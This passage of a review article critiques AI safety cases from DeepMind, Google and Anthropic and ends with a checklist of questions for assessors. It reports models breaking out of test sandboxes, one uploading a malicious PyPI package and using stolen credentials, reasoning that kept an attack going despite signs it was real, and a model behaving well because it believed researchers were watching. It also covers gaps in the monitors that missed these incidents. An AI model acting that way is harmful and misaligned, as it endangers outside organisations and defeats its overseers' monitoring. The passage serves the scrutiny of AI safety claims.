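DeepMind intended the case to cover immediate successors for up to four months. The review points out that planning, creativity and an understanding of other minds contribute to stealth and also make products more useful. DeepMind would therefore be working to improve the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

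Two members of the team also tried to weigh the evidence in much the same way as a likelihood ratio does. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence, but its outputs were not directly useful because the probabilities were too subjective and the test results overlapped. The same problems could affect the method used for the coding agent, although its reviewers at least have measured detection rates to start from.

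The review also has limits, because the team set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy and applied the standards of a deployment decision to a document that may not have been written for one. The team says that the faults reflect the state of the whole field. Many of its doubts had already emerged when the members first read the case separately, which suggests that even a short outside review could be worthwhile.

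### Google's later report on Gemini 4

Google published 217 pages on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon in 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomes the detail but complains that many scores come with no way to tell what they mean. He also accuses Google of switching Argon's comparison model between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always wins.

Changing the comparison in this way can make a model appear to have improved when it has not. Suppose three models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The newest will beat a given older model on about half the measures, but it will beat at least one of the two on about two-thirds of them. A developer who picks the comparison after seeing the scores can report progress on all of those.

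Argon also recognised tests much more often than its predecessors, and thezvi found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. He quotes reasoning in which the model decides not to hijack a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The model behaved well, but this reason might not apply when it thinks no researcher is watching.

### The breaches that came to light in July

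On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August its staff found a fourth incident in records the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

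In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

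Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation. Staff reran the model from points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same tool outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

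These events do not show that the April verdict was wrong. They involved Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6, but not Mythos Preview. All four models were running without the usual cyber safeguards and kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no hidden goals or attempts to escape oversight. The April report had described the same kind of recklessness and warned that sandboxes might sometimes be misconfigured.

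The incidents do weaken the reasoning behind the verdict. The fourth happened in January, about three months before Anthropic published the report, and involved an early version of Mythos Preview's immediate predecessor. When Anthropic cited the lack of warning signs from earlier models, it had an unread record of a real attack in its files. The attack did not reveal a hidden goal, so it doesn't contradict what Anthropic wrote about such goals. But if a serious incident could go unnoticed for about seven months, the absence of reports was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

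The incidents also occurred in a gap that the April report had acknowledged, as automated monitoring of internal use did not cover most evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. In a backtest, its new real-time blocking monitors reliably caught these behaviours. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

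Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The auditors had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signals about whether it was real. This is the third explanation from the April report, in which the assessment fails to bring out a tendency that exists. Reviewers should now give that explanation more weight for similar models.

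TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that Gemini models entered three companies' systems during tests run by the firm Irregular. They got out through the same flaws that had let out models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular said it had fixed all the known problems. Gemini got into the companies' systems by guessing passwords or finding them in a public database, which took little stealth. Google said the models stopped each time, so these cases only slightly support the objection to DeepMind's first premise.

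Anthropic's next full risk report, published in August, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although the company thought the evidence could still support "very low". The new rating applied to a newer set of models, so it did not retract the verdict on Mythos Preview. The report covered the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic disclosed the breaches.

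It also showed that the model's reasoning had again leaked into the calculation of rewards, in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the investment platform Webull. Anthropic aims to bring this below 0.1%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists further lapses, including agents that had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four breaches independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the periods when the breaches occurred.

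### What to ask of the next assessment

Each of these faults suggests a question that a reviewer could put to any developer:

| Question | The fault behind it |
|---|---|
| What harm, which system and whose use does the claim cover, and what decision depends on it? | DeepMind left severe harm and internal deployment undefined |
| Could the harm happen without the abilities that the tests measure? | The CrowdStrike accident needed no stealth |
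| Which evidence would look different if the model were hiding something? | DeepMind relied on behavioural tests alone |
| If an earlier model had failed badly, who would have noticed? | A breach in January went undiscovered until August |
| Which planted flaws did the audit miss, and which situations did it never create? | Anthropic's audit missed the memory-file saboteur, and no test resembled the July breaches |
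| Where is the model used without monitoring? | Anthropic's automated monitoring left out most evaluations |
| Does the explanation of an incident depend on what the model wrote about itself? | Anthropic at first accepted that its models believed they were in a simulation |
| Has the developer fixed the cause of its earlier process errors? | Reasoning leaked into reward calculations again after the April report |
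| How do the separate ratings lead to the overall verdict? | Anthropic gave no rule for getting from "weak" and "moderate" to "very low" |
| Did the developer choose the comparison model before seeing the scores? | thezvi found that Google's comparisons for Gemini 4 Argon kept changing |
| Which new ability or tool would make the assessment invalid? | DeepMind set a period of four months but no such trigger |
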